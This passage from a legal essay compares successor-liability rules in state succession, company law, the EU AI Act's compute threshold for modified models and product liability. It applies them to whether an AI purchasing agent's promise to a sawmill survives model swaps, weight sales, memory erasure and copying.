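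The commercial banks that had lent to Yugoslavia had better protection. A 1988 refinancing agreement had made borrowers in all the republics liable for one another's debts, so each new state risked having to pay for the rest. Slovenia freed itself from this liability in the mid-1990s by accepting 18% of the debt, somewhat more than its share under the IMF key. All five states ratified the 2001 succession agreement, which took effect on 2 June 2004, the day the United Nations registered it.

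The Soviet republics also began by splitting debts and foreign assets by percentage. Agreements of 1991 and 1992 gave Russia 61.34% of both, Ukraine 16.37% and Estonia 0.62%. According to Shaw, these shares were based on each republic's exports, imports, output and population. Creditors doubted that the smaller republics would pay. In 1993 Russia claimed all the assets and all the debts for itself, and most of the others agreed, though Ukraine's parliament never ratified its deal. Russia made the last payment on the Soviet Union's foreign debt in 2017, to Bosnia, which was owed the money as a successor to Yugoslavia.

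### Missiles in four countries

Assigning each state a percentage did not work for nuclear weapons. In July 1991 the Soviet Union and the United States signed START, a treaty limiting long-range missiles, bombers and warheads. When the Soviet Union dissolved five months later, the missiles were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China together, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

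The four states and the United States dealt with this in the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992. All four took on the Soviet Union's duties under START and had to agree among themselves how to stay within its limits. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep nuclear weapons, and only Russia held that status, as the continuation of the Soviet Union. The other three promised to join the treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

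The obligation to disarm therefore fell on every state that had the missiles, while only Russia, as the continuing state, kept the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear-weapon state. Without a continuing state, there might have been four claims to that status or none. Ukraine hesitated to give up its warheads because they were the one Soviet asset that might deter Russia. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994, after Russia, Britain and the United States had promised in Budapest to respect its borders, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. No rule of succession could have helped Ukraine, because Russia had made the promise itself.

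### Wrongs the old state committed

Successors can bargain over a debt because it has an amount and a creditor, but it is much less clear who answers for an old state's crimes. In July 1999 Croatia sued the Federal Republic for genocide, though many of the acts it complained of had taken place in 1991, before the Federal Republic existed. The ICJ records that Serbia remained the only defendant after Montenegro left in 2006.

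Croatia offered two reasons why Serbia should answer for acts committed in 1991. It argued first that the people directing the Yugoslav army were already acting for the state they would proclaim the next April, so the acts were that state's own. The law has such a rule for rebel movements that succeed in founding a state. Second, it argued that if the acts belonged to the old Yugoslavia, its responsibility had passed to the new one.

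The judges rejected the first argument because the Genocide Convention did not bind the Federal Republic before it existed. They decided by 11 votes to 6 that they could consider the second. To win, Croatia had to prove that the acts broke the Convention, that they were attributable to the old Yugoslavia, and that Serbia had inherited responsibility for them. The judges did not reach the question of inheritance because they found that Serb forces had killed and abused many Croats, but without intent to destroy the group, which genocide requires. According to the ICJ's *The Court rejects Croatia’s claim and Serbia’s counter-claim* (2015), the judges rejected Croatia's claim by 15 votes to 2 and Serbia's own claim of genocide unanimously.

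Peter Tomka, then the ICJ's president, thought the judges should not have considered inheritance at all. The Genocide Convention lets them settle disputes about whether a party has fulfilled it, and in his view that does not cover a dispute about who inherits the old Yugoslavia's responsibility. He also warned against confusing continuity of the people involved with continuity in law (ICJ summary of his opinion, 2015). Chief Judge Coffin had taken the opposite approach to the oven maker in *Cyr*, where he counted the same employees in the same plant heavily against the new company. Tomka's reading fits the treaty's words better, but the majority's approach leaves open a way to hold somebody responsible when a state commits genocide and then dissolves.

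In *Declaration of Judge Xue*, the judge reserved her position on whether inherited responsibility could give the ICJ jurisdiction. She could find little general law on the subject. Soon afterwards, in 2017, the International Law Commission took up the topic to try to develop some, and appointed the Czech lawyer Pavel Šturma to lead the work.

Dumberry's *A critical analysis of the work of the ILC on ‘State Succession’* describes how the ILC's project shrank. Šturma proposed draft articles under which a surviving old state would normally stay responsible for its own wrongs. Suppose a self-governing province seizes a foreign investor's factory without paying, then becomes independent and keeps the factory. Under one exception, the duty to compensate could pass to the new state because the authority that seized the factory had become its government. Under another, it could pass because the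 seizure was directly linked to the new state's territory.

A drafting committee turned the articles into guidelines and removed both exceptions. The guidelines say that the new state and the injured state "should endeavour" to reach an agreement, but set no consequence if they don't. In 2024 the Commission decided to stop work on the guidelines and finish with a report on the difficulties.

Dumberry calls this a missed opportunity, because states can now leave a wrong without a remedy. He isn't neutral, since he co-wrote a book on the private scholars' resolution of 2015, which Šturma's early drafts resembled. Russia complained that Šturma had relied on that resolution and on Dumberry's works instead of on the Commission's own earlier work on succession. The Netherlands also objected to his reliance on academic writing and urged a more thorough study of state practice. The Dutch objection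 has some force, since practice is scarce and many governments still hold that a new state never inherits responsibility for wrongs. But Dumberry answers one of their main objections well. Under the proposal, the new state would sometimes have to pay without being blamed for something it didn't do, and in the factory case it would be paying for something it still owns.

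## The European rule on when a modified AI model counts as a new one

A company that modifies another company's AI model can become its "provider", the company responsible for it under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a numerical test for when this happens.

The test covers general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. As a rough guide, the Commission includes any model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and whose training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds 10²³. A provider must normally document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also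 evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

### One third of the original compute

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify how much a company must change a model to create a new one. The Commission says the company must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

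Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is one third of that, or 10²⁵. A second company that uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations for further training, 20% of the original amount, stays below the threshold. If it uses 1.2 × 10²⁵, or 40%, it becomes the provider of the modified model.

Few companies use more than a third of a model's original training compute to train it further. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. Further training leaves *P* the same, so a company crosses the threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Training a model with 333 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company would need more than 5 trillion further tokens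 to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of the company's own letters would take less than a thousandth of 1% of the original compute, though it might noticeably change how the model writes to suppliers.

If the second company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The substitute is usually stricter, because most models in each group were trained with more compute than the threshold.

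| Further training of a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations | By the original developer | By a company that knows the original figure | By a company that can't find it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ (20%) | Same model | No new provider | New provider |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ (40%) | Same model | New provider | New provider |

A developer that keeps its compute figure secret can therefore turn a customer into a provider. Even a known figure is approximate, since the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. If the estimates for the original training and the modification were each off by 30% in opposite directions, the 20% change could really be 37%, and the 40% change could be 22%.

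### The same training by the original developer

The Commission treats a model's "lifecycle" as starting with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, is part of the same lifecycle, even after release. The developer in the example could add 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations of training, or several times that, and would still legally have the same model. A new pre-training run starts a new model, even if the developer sells it under the old name and customers notice no difference. The pre-training run therefore identifies a model much as an entry in the register identifies a company.

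Identical training therefore has different legal results depending on who does it. This makes sense if the rule is meant to identify a responsible company rather than to describe models. A developer that updates its own model is already the provider and must keep its documents and risk assessments up to date. The Commission reasons that when someone else heavily modifies the model, the original developer can't reasonably foresee how the risks will change.

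It can be hard to tell who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model over the internet. The customer supplies the examples and pays for the training, but the developer's computers adjust the weights and the customer never receives them. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. The developer could then count as the modifier, even though the customer chose the training examples.

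### What the new provider owes

A company whose modified model counts as a new one has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. It therefore takes on less than the survivor of a statutory merger, which would take over all of the original provider's duties.

The large exception is for models with systemic risk. If the original model was in that category, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the new provider must meet all the extra duties, including notifying the Commission. The company that made the 40% change would have these duties, because the original model was trained with well over 10²⁵ operations. It would have to assess the risks of a model that someone else mostly built, possibly without knowing much about how they built it.

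The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

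The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines as technology and the market change, and it already raised one threshold while drafting them. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a working paper from earlier that year suggested 10²² operations as the mark of a general-purpose model, and the final text set it at 10²³. The one-third rule appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026.

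### How well compute measures change

The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily, often before training starts. A test based on capabilities would require experiments, and the two companies might disagree about the results.

However, compute measures how much training a model received, not how the training changed the model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a related measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was answering a proposal that AI companies use loss to set shared limits on development, not writing about the AI Act. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks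 and is rewarded for good results.

The omission matters a great deal because models with similar loss can differ in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Training compute is a better measure than loss in this respect because it includes reinforcement learning. But it counts every operation equally, whether the operation teaches a model to plan a month's purchases or improves its grammar.

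Another problem is that better methods can make models more capable without more computation. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained tiny models using published methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ operations, they found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The tests were fairly easy, and the exact figures may not hold for large models.

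This problem affects even a ratio of two amounts in the same unit, because the original training and the modification can be years apart. Suppose the developer trained its model in 2023 and the second company modifies it in 2026 with methods that are five times as efficient. The company's 6 × 10²⁴ operations then achieve what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ in 2023, as much as the whole original training run, but they still count as 20% of it under the Commission's criterion.

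Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If public estimates for other developers' models are also too high, a company that relies on them will set its own threshold too high and may become a provider without realizing it.

Changing the system prompt or wiping the memory uses no training compute, so the rule gives these changes little or no weight. When a new model is distilled from an older one, meaning trained to imitate it, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the older model, although much of the new model's ability may come from it.

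The one-third figure is only an indication, which is the best defense of it. The European Commission could still find that a small but drastic modification created a new model, or that a large one changed little. But the Commission's public summary says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third figure as the test. Most companies will probably rely on the number, which makes the rule predictable but ties it less closely to what changed in the model.

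### Models that keep learning

The rule works best when a company modifies a model once and then releases it. Suppose instead that the second company retrains the model every week on new data, using 2 × 10²³ operations each time, less than 1% of the original 3 × 10²⁵. If the Commission counted each update separately, the company would never become a provider. If the Commission added them up, the company would become one with the 51st update, almost a year after it started, although the model might have changed no more that week than in any other.

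The guidelines define training compute as cumulative for models with systemic risk, which favors adding the updates together. But they don't specify when one modification ends and the next begins. If the original developer made the weekly updates, how to count them wouldn't matter, because the lifecycle rule would treat the result as the same model even after ten years.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

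The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring staff or grading exams. A system is the finished product, which may contain a general-purpose model. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change, however much compute it uses, is a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

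*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) illustrates the test with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a tool that analyzes videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification. The retailer would then replace the vendor as the provider of the altered system, though the vendor would still have to cooperate. The law thus transfers responsibility from one company to another without the consent of either, which novation would require.

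If the vendor instead replaces the underlying model with a much more accurate one, whether the system counts as new depends on whether the original assessment covered that change. Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the outset don't make the system new, even if it keeps learning after its sale. The vendor therefore has a reason to describe future changes as broadly as it can. Unlike the lifecycle rule, this test can treat a company's own update as creating a new system that needs a fresh assessment.

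Schnurr's hospital example shows what can go wrong when the law treats each system separately. One program estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that score to set the alarms that warn nurses when a patient's condition worsens. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan declared in advance, so the change probably doesn't count as substantial. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm program.

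The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, which the AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. The delay does less harm because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, lawmakers have postponed the duties for hiring software and similar systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Who pays when a modified product hurts someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) also uses the term "substantial modification", but to decide who must compensate injured people. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive uses the threshold in product safety law where there is one. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes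 the nature of the hazard or raises the risk.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it to others is liable as a manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't change. Unlike the new Alad, such a company can be liable without buying the business that made the product, but only if it has altered the product.

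The manufacturer's own updates can also be substantial modifications. Injured people normally lose their right to compensation ten years after the product went on sale, but a substantial modification restarts that period. The directive's preamble applies this rule to software updates and to AI systems that change through continuous learning. A developer's update could therefore create a new product under this time limit while the AI Act still treated the model inside it as the same one.

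Neither law determines who must keep a promise. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. The directive entitles individuals to compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so the sawmill whose quotes leaked would have no claim under it.

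## The legal tests compared and applied to a line of AI models

The tests for companies, employers and states deal with inherited promises more directly than European AI law does. They differ in what must carry over from predecessor to successor, which obligations pass, and who can block the transfer.

| Test | What must continue | What passes | Does notice matter? | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
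| Same company or state, after a share sale or change of government | The legal person | Everything, because the debtor is the same | No | Nobody, though a contract may let the counterparty leave |
| De facto merger and mere continuation | Usually some of the owners | The seller's debts in general | No | The buyer, by paying cash and leaving the old owners out |
| Product-line rule | The product line and its goodwill | Strict liability for defects in old units | No | The buyer, by dropping the product |
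| Continuity of enterprise | Staff, premises and operations | Product injuries | No | The buyer, by changing the business |
| US duty to bargain | The work, with a majority of the new workforce coming from the old business | A duty to negotiate, but not the old contract | Only for the old employer's labor violations | The new employer, by hiring other people |
| EU transfer directive | An organized business activity | Employment contracts | No | The worker, or in some trades a new employer that takes on none of the staff |
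| Free-and-clear sale | Nothing | Usually only what the buyer accepts | Yes, claimants need notice of the sale | The buyer and seller, with a court's approval |
| Treaties after a state dissolves | Territory, for borders and rivers | Territorial duties, with mixed practice on the rest | No | Nobody alone for territorial duties, either side for many others |
| Debts after a state dissolves | A link between the debt and a place, if it has one | Local debts go with the place, and the successors share the rest | No | The successors and creditors, by agreeing on something else |

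A company's debts of every kind pass only when the debtor is still the same legal person or has some of the same owners, and in those cases resemblance between the businesses matters little. When courts do rely on resemblance, they pass on a narrower group of obligations, such as injury claims. The EU directive comes closest to an exception, since a similar business can inherit whole contracts, but only employment contracts. A supplier with an ordinary contract therefore has to rely on the tests in the first two rows of the table, unless the successor agreed to take over the contract.

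In most rows, the successor can avoid the obligation by arranging its affairs differently, though usually at some expense. A buyer that drops a respected ladder brand loses customers, and an employer that replaces the old workforce has to train new workers. Renaming an AI agent takes seconds, so operators could easily get around a rule that depended on how closely a new agent resembled the old one.

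### Six changes to one agent

Suppose the furniture maker's agent makes the sawmill a firmer promise than before, to buy $20,000 of timber a month for 24 months and keep the mill's quotes secret. The furniture maker runs the agent on its own copy of a model, so it can retrain, copy or sell the weights. Assume the deal is valid. The newsletter article *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed* points out that US statutes on electronic transactions let automated systems form binding contracts. After six months, with $360,000 of orders still to come, one of six changes happens.

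Engineers have their own tests of whether one AI system continues another. The network-equipment company Cisco counts a model as descended from an older one if its training started from the older model's weights, if it was distilled from the older model, if it was made by compressing, merging or converting the older weights, or if the two files are identical. Any chain of these steps also counts. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) instead defines an agent by its recorded identity, its memory and its own software, and treats the model as a replaceable part.

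| Change | Same operator? | Descended from the old model, on Cisco's test? | Same agent, on Zhao and Zhao's test? | Who owes the mill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | The furniture maker |
| Newly trained model with the old name and memory | Yes | No | Yes | The furniture maker |
| Distillation by another firm | No | Yes | No | The furniture maker |
| Sale of the weights to an unrelated company | No | Yes | No | The furniture maker |
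| Split into two copies | Yes, if the furniture maker keeps both | Yes, both | Both share its history, but only one can have sole authority | The furniture maker |
| Same weights, memory erased, new name | Yes | Yes | No | The furniture maker |

The furniture maker made the promise, so it owes the mill in all six cases. The technical tests give opposite results in four of them. For example, Cisco's test links the old agent to the renamed one but not to the newly trained model, while Zhao and Zhao's test does the reverse.

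The changes still matter because they affect whether anyone else also owes the mill something, and whether the orders and the secrecy continue in practice. A model swap under one operator resembles a change of government, a change of operator resembles an asset sale, and a split resembles the dissolution of a state. No court has adopted these comparisons, and no published work seems to have made them.

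### A new model under the same operator

When Costa Rica's restored government cancelled Tinoco's contracts, Costa Rica was still the state that had made them. Likewise, the furniture maker is still the party that made its commitments after it lightly fine-tunes the model, installs a newly trained one, or erases the agent's memory and renames it, so a court has no successor to look for.

Comparing the new model to a new purchasing manager would be simpler and give the same result. The comparison with a government is stronger because a revolution can replace everyone who makes decisions, and the new leaders may reject everything the old ones agreed to. It also includes Taft's limit on inherited promises, that a change of government does not make a contract valid if it was void from the start. If the furniture maker had told the mill that any deal above $100,000 needed a director's signature,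 the agent's $480,000 promise might never have bound the company, whichever model it used later.

Companies already make swaps like these. In a shopkeeping experiment with Andon Labs, Anthropic ran an agent called Claudius on Claude Sonnet 3.7, then moved it to Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, with new instructions and tools. Lawfare reports that the coding company Cursor updates one of its models several times a day. Even two updates a day would take an agent through more than 1,400 versions in two years. If each version counted as a new party, a two-year promise would be worth almost nothing. Light fine-tuning is the easiest of the six cases, because the operator, name, memory and activity all continue.

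The comparison is weaker on what the successor can find out about earlier commitments. A new government usually inherits archives and officials who remember the treaties, but a new model has only the instructions, files and memory that somebody gives it. The newly trained model therefore depends heavily on being given the old model's memory.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested what carries over through such a memory. They swapped models partway through long series of tasks, including online shopping, and gave the new model the old one's history. The new model tended to pick up the old one's habits. In the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one when each had its own history. After inheriting the smaller model's history, the larger model did these things barely more often than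 the smaller one.

Summarizing the history weakened this effect but sometimes reduced performance. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it completed about 29% of the remaining tasks with the full history and about 15% with summaries. The old memory could therefore plausibly carry some of the agent's conduct toward the mill into a new model. But Choi and colleagues did not test promises. Unlike a habit of checking prices, which may show up throughout a long history, a promise of secrecy may take up a single line that a summary leaves out.

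Erasing the memory is certain to remove that line. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a user asks an agent for a reminder tomorrow and the agent agrees, although nothing in its setup lasts beyond the conversation. An agent without lasting memory can make a 24-month promise in the same way. The furniture maker would still owe the mill $20,000 in orders a month, but its system would have no record of that obligation.

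Erasing the agent's memory can make a secret less safe. Suppose the furniture maker had earlier fine-tuned the model on its own correspondence, including the mill's quotes. The available methods for deleting information from a model's weights after training are approximate and offer no general guarantee, according to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026). The renamed agent might still be able to reproduce the quotes but have no record that they are secret.

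The promise would be safer in software outside the model, such as a filter that blocks any message containing the mill's quotes unless the message is going to the mill. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put ten models behind the same external rules. The rules narrowed the gap between the models' highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. The study did not test replacing one model with another during use, so it is only indirect evidence that a filter would protect the mill through a swap.

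### A change the sawmill cannot see

The mill may never learn that the furniture maker has changed the model, because the emails still come from the same address. An operator that rents its model may not know either. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a guide to AI risks in finance, warns that providers may retrain or redesign a model without telling customers or letting them stay on the old version. *KBF* (2026) explains that companies that resell access to models also have an incentive to charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheap one.

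Existing methods for detecting a substituted model suit an auditor better than the sawmill. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a series of small tasks and compares its choice of tools with that of a trusted copy of the advertised model. The method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with the harder case of a service that answers only some requests with a different model. Its method uses the text that the service returns, but the auditor must be able to run the advertised model for comparison. The mill has no trusted copy of the furniture maker's model, and nobody told it which model it was dealing with.

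A change of government is usually public, whereas the mill may not know that the model has been swapped. The legal result is the same, because the furniture maker is bound by its orders whether or not the mill knows. But a bank that hears of a coup can protect itself by stopping its lending, and the mill loses that chance if it keeps sending quotes without knowing about the swap.

A contract can require the missing notice. According to Above the Law's *Agentic AI Is Forcing Contracts To Govern Continuous Behavior* (2026), a few commercial agreements in 2025 began tying audit rights to material changes in a system instead of to annual schedules. The mill could ask for something like a change-of-control clause, which would require the furniture maker to give notice before replacing the model or erasing its memory and let the mill withhold quotes until it was satisfied. The clause would need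 to define which changes count, or the mill would receive far too many notices about an agent that is updated twice a day.

Sometimes the operator has no choice about the change. Anthropic suspended access to two models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* notes that providers' standard terms often excuse the provider if a government order intervenes, while the customer must usually keep paying. Such a term does not bind the mill, which never agreed to it. The furniture maker could still order its timber by telephone, so it would struggle to use the loss of a model as an excuse for not buying.

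### A new operator for the old weights

Suppose a kitchen company unrelated to the furniture maker buys the weights for $50,000. This resembles an asset sale. The kitchen company made no promise to the mill, shares no owner with the furniture maker and did not agree to take over the contract, so it owes the mill no orders, even if its agent negotiates exactly as the old one did. A firm that distills the agent has even less connection to the promise, because it may have bought nothing.

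A company can sell a model's weights and keep a copy, which it cannot do with a ladder factory. Much of the pressure for successor liability comes from sales that leave an empty company behind, as in Herbert Ray's case. After this sale, the furniture maker still has its workshop, its bank account and its own copy of the model, plus $50,000 in cash. This makes the comparison with an asset sale less exact, but it also weakens the case for making the buyer pay, because the mill can still sue the company it dealt with.

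That does little to protect secrets. If fine-tuning put the mill's quotes into the weights, the kitchen company may now have them too. Distillation could spread information further. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* warns that a later model can have an ability derived from someone's work without containing any of the original material, which makes the source harder to trace.

The treaty on the Danube dams may be a better comparison for secrecy. It bound Slovakia because it attached to a stretch of river, and a duty of secrecy could similarly attach to the quotes, whoever holds them. Trade secret law already works a little like this, since it can bind a company that acquires a secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that someone disclosed it in breach of a duty. But a river stays in place where everyone can see it, while the kitchen company may not know that the weights contain the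 quotes or that anyone promised to keep them secret.

The furniture maker could attach a written warning to the weights, but it might not survive many transfers. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licenses from datasets to AI models and then to the applications that used them. Licenses that let people do almost anything survived the whole chain in 95.1% of cases, while every category that imposed obligations survived in fewer than 7%. Public licenses are an imperfect guide to private promises, because the mill would have a stronger reason to check than most people who publish free datasets, but a written warning is still weak protection after a few transfers.

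Legislators or courts could adopt a stricter rule under which obligations follow the weights. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes one for copyright. If a court found a model tainted by infringement, the taint would pass to any model that began from its weights, learned from it by distillation, merged with it or trained to a material extent on its output. A similar rule for contracts would bind both the kitchen company and the distilling firm to buy the mill's timber. The reasoning suits copyright much better than contracts. Infringing material may have helped to make the first model useful, in which case later owners benefit from the wrong, whereas the agent's promise to the mill did not make it any better at buying timber.

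An obligation that followed the weights would also need somebody to pay it, since a model has no money. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a solution from maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself when its owner is out of reach. This puts pressure on the owner, who can't sail the ship while it is under arrest. But if a court seized one copy of an agent's weights, the owner could keep running another.

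A claim against the computers or the bank account would be more effective, but those belong to an operator that the mill could sue anyway. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) also warns that making AI systems themselves liable could give the people behind them new protection from liability, when companies' limited liability already encourages some owners to take too much risk. Arbel and colleagues would have AI agents act through companies that own property, which would provide assets to claim and tie the debt to a company rather than to a set of weights.

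#### When the whole business moves

The comparison with an asset sale is closer if the furniture maker sells its entire business to a new company, including the agent, its memory, the supplier accounts and the staff. As they stand, most of the legal tests would not cover a timber contract, but extending them to cover one shows how much they conflict.

| Test | The remaining orders | The secrecy promise |
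|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Pass if some of the old owners have a stake in the buyer and the other signs of continuity are present | Passes on the same terms |
| Product line | Do not pass, even if the buyer keeps the brand, because the rule covers only defects | Does not pass |
| Continuity of enterprise, extended to contracts | Pass, because the business is much the same | Passes |
| US duty to bargain, extended to suppliers | The buyer must negotiate but can reject the old terms | The buyer must negotiate |
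| EU transfer directive, extended to suppliers | Pass, but the mill can refuse the new customer | Passes |
| Free-and-clear sale | Do not pass if the mill had proper notice | Does not pass, though trade secret law might still apply |
| Territorial treaties | Do not pass | Passes with the quotes |

The duty to bargain is the most sensible compromise. A buyer that has never read the agent's messages can't lower its price to account for $360,000 of unwanted timber, and the old company still exists to pay damages. But it would be reasonable to require the buyer to tell the mill who now runs the agent, and to discuss terms before using the old quotes. That would be a small burden and would give the mill the warning that CompressAir never received.

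The warning is especially useful because an agent with its old memory can write to the mill as though nothing had happened. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a proposal for checking changes to long-lived AI agents, treats a claim to succeed another agent as an act that needs its own authority, even if the agent's stored state is identical. The general rule on asset sales leads to the same result, because remembering the old deal perfectly doesn't make the buyer a party to it.

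Regulatory duties can pass on different terms from promises. Suppose the kitchen company fine-tunes the model lightly and sells it to others under its own brand. The fine-tuning would fall below the EU's one-third compute threshold, so the original developer would normally stay responsible. Orrick points to a likely exception when a company puts a modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. The kitchen company could then become the model's provider and still owe the mill nothing.

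It may be hard to tell whether the operator has changed. If a software supplier runs the agent for the furniture maker and then sells its own business, the agent still buys timber on the furniture maker's behalf, so the operator is the same. If the furniture maker's shareholders move the business into a new company for very little money, the operator has changed, but the mere-continuation exception would probably make the new company pay. A court could reach both results from ordinary facts about the companies, without knowing anything about the model.

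### Two copies and one promise

Suppose instead that the furniture maker copies the agent, including its weights and memory, so that two agents can share the work. The furniture maker still owes the mill only one set of orders, but each copy has a record that it must buy $20,000 of timber in July. The furniture maker gets $40,000 of timber if both copies place the order, and the mill sells nothing if each leaves it to the other.

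While the furniture maker runs both copies, this looks more like a government opening a second ministry than a state dissolving. The comparison with a dissolution fits when the copies go to different operators, for example if the furniture maker divides into a chair company and a table company with one copy each. A divisional merger plan could assign the timber contract to either company or split it. If the chair company uses 70% of the timber, it might take $14,000 of the monthly orders and the table company $6,000, or $252,000 and $108,000 over the remaining 18 months. Yugoslavia's successors similarly divided its general debts by percentage.

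Secrecy can't be divided like this. Both companies have the quotes, so the mill needs both to keep them secret. Copying an agent also differs from dissolving a state because each copy has all of the original's abilities, whereas each successor to Yugoslavia got only part of its territory and reserves. The original can also keep running alongside its copy. Even a retired model may come back, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, as *Model weight preservation* discusses.

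#### Why the structure cannot choose

If only one copy may place the July order, someone has to decide which one. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) shows that the copies' history may not be enough to decide this.

Shkrob represents an agent's history as a set of states connected by changes such as training, copying or deletion. A rule for recognizing successors is "structural" if it depends only on this pattern and not on the names of the items in it. Suppose the original agent, O, becomes copies A and B, and everything in the record about A is equally true of B. The record then contains two facts:

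- O was copied to A.
- O was copied to B.

Swapping the names A and B gives the same two facts in a different order, so the record is unchanged and a structural rule must give the same result. If the rule recognized only A before the swap, it would have to recognize only B afterward, which is a different result. The rule can therefore recognize both copies or neither, but not exactly one. In symbols, let σ be the swap of A and B, and let S give each copy's status. A structural rule must satisfy S(σ(A)) = S(A), and σ(A) = B, so S(B) = S(A).

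The secrecy promise causes no difficulty here because the rule can bind both copies, but the July order does because the furniture maker needs exactly one copy to handle it. Shkrob similarly distinguishes keeping a quality from holding an authority. Two copies may both stay honest while only one has permission to spend money.

The argument extends to any number of copies. A structural rule must accept or reject interchangeable copies as a group, so if there are three, it can recognize all three or none. If one of the three has had extra training, that copy is no longer interchangeable with the others, and the rule can recognize it alone.

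Shkrob gives an example from algebra. The expression *x*² + 1 cannot be factored using real numbers, but with complex numbers it factors into (*x* − *i*)(*x* + *i*). Swapping *i* and −*i* throughout leaves all the arithmetic correct, so nothing in the arithmetic makes either one "the" square root of −1, and mathematicians call one of them *i* by convention.

The furniture maker can break the tie in three ways:

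- It can record more detail, such as which copy has a connection to the ordering system.
- It can adopt a rule from outside the structure, such as choosing the copy named in its contract with the mill.
- It can change what needs deciding, for example by switching one copy off.

Added detail makes it possible to choose between A and B without justifying the choice. If A started running three seconds before B, that is a weak reason to give A the mill's account.

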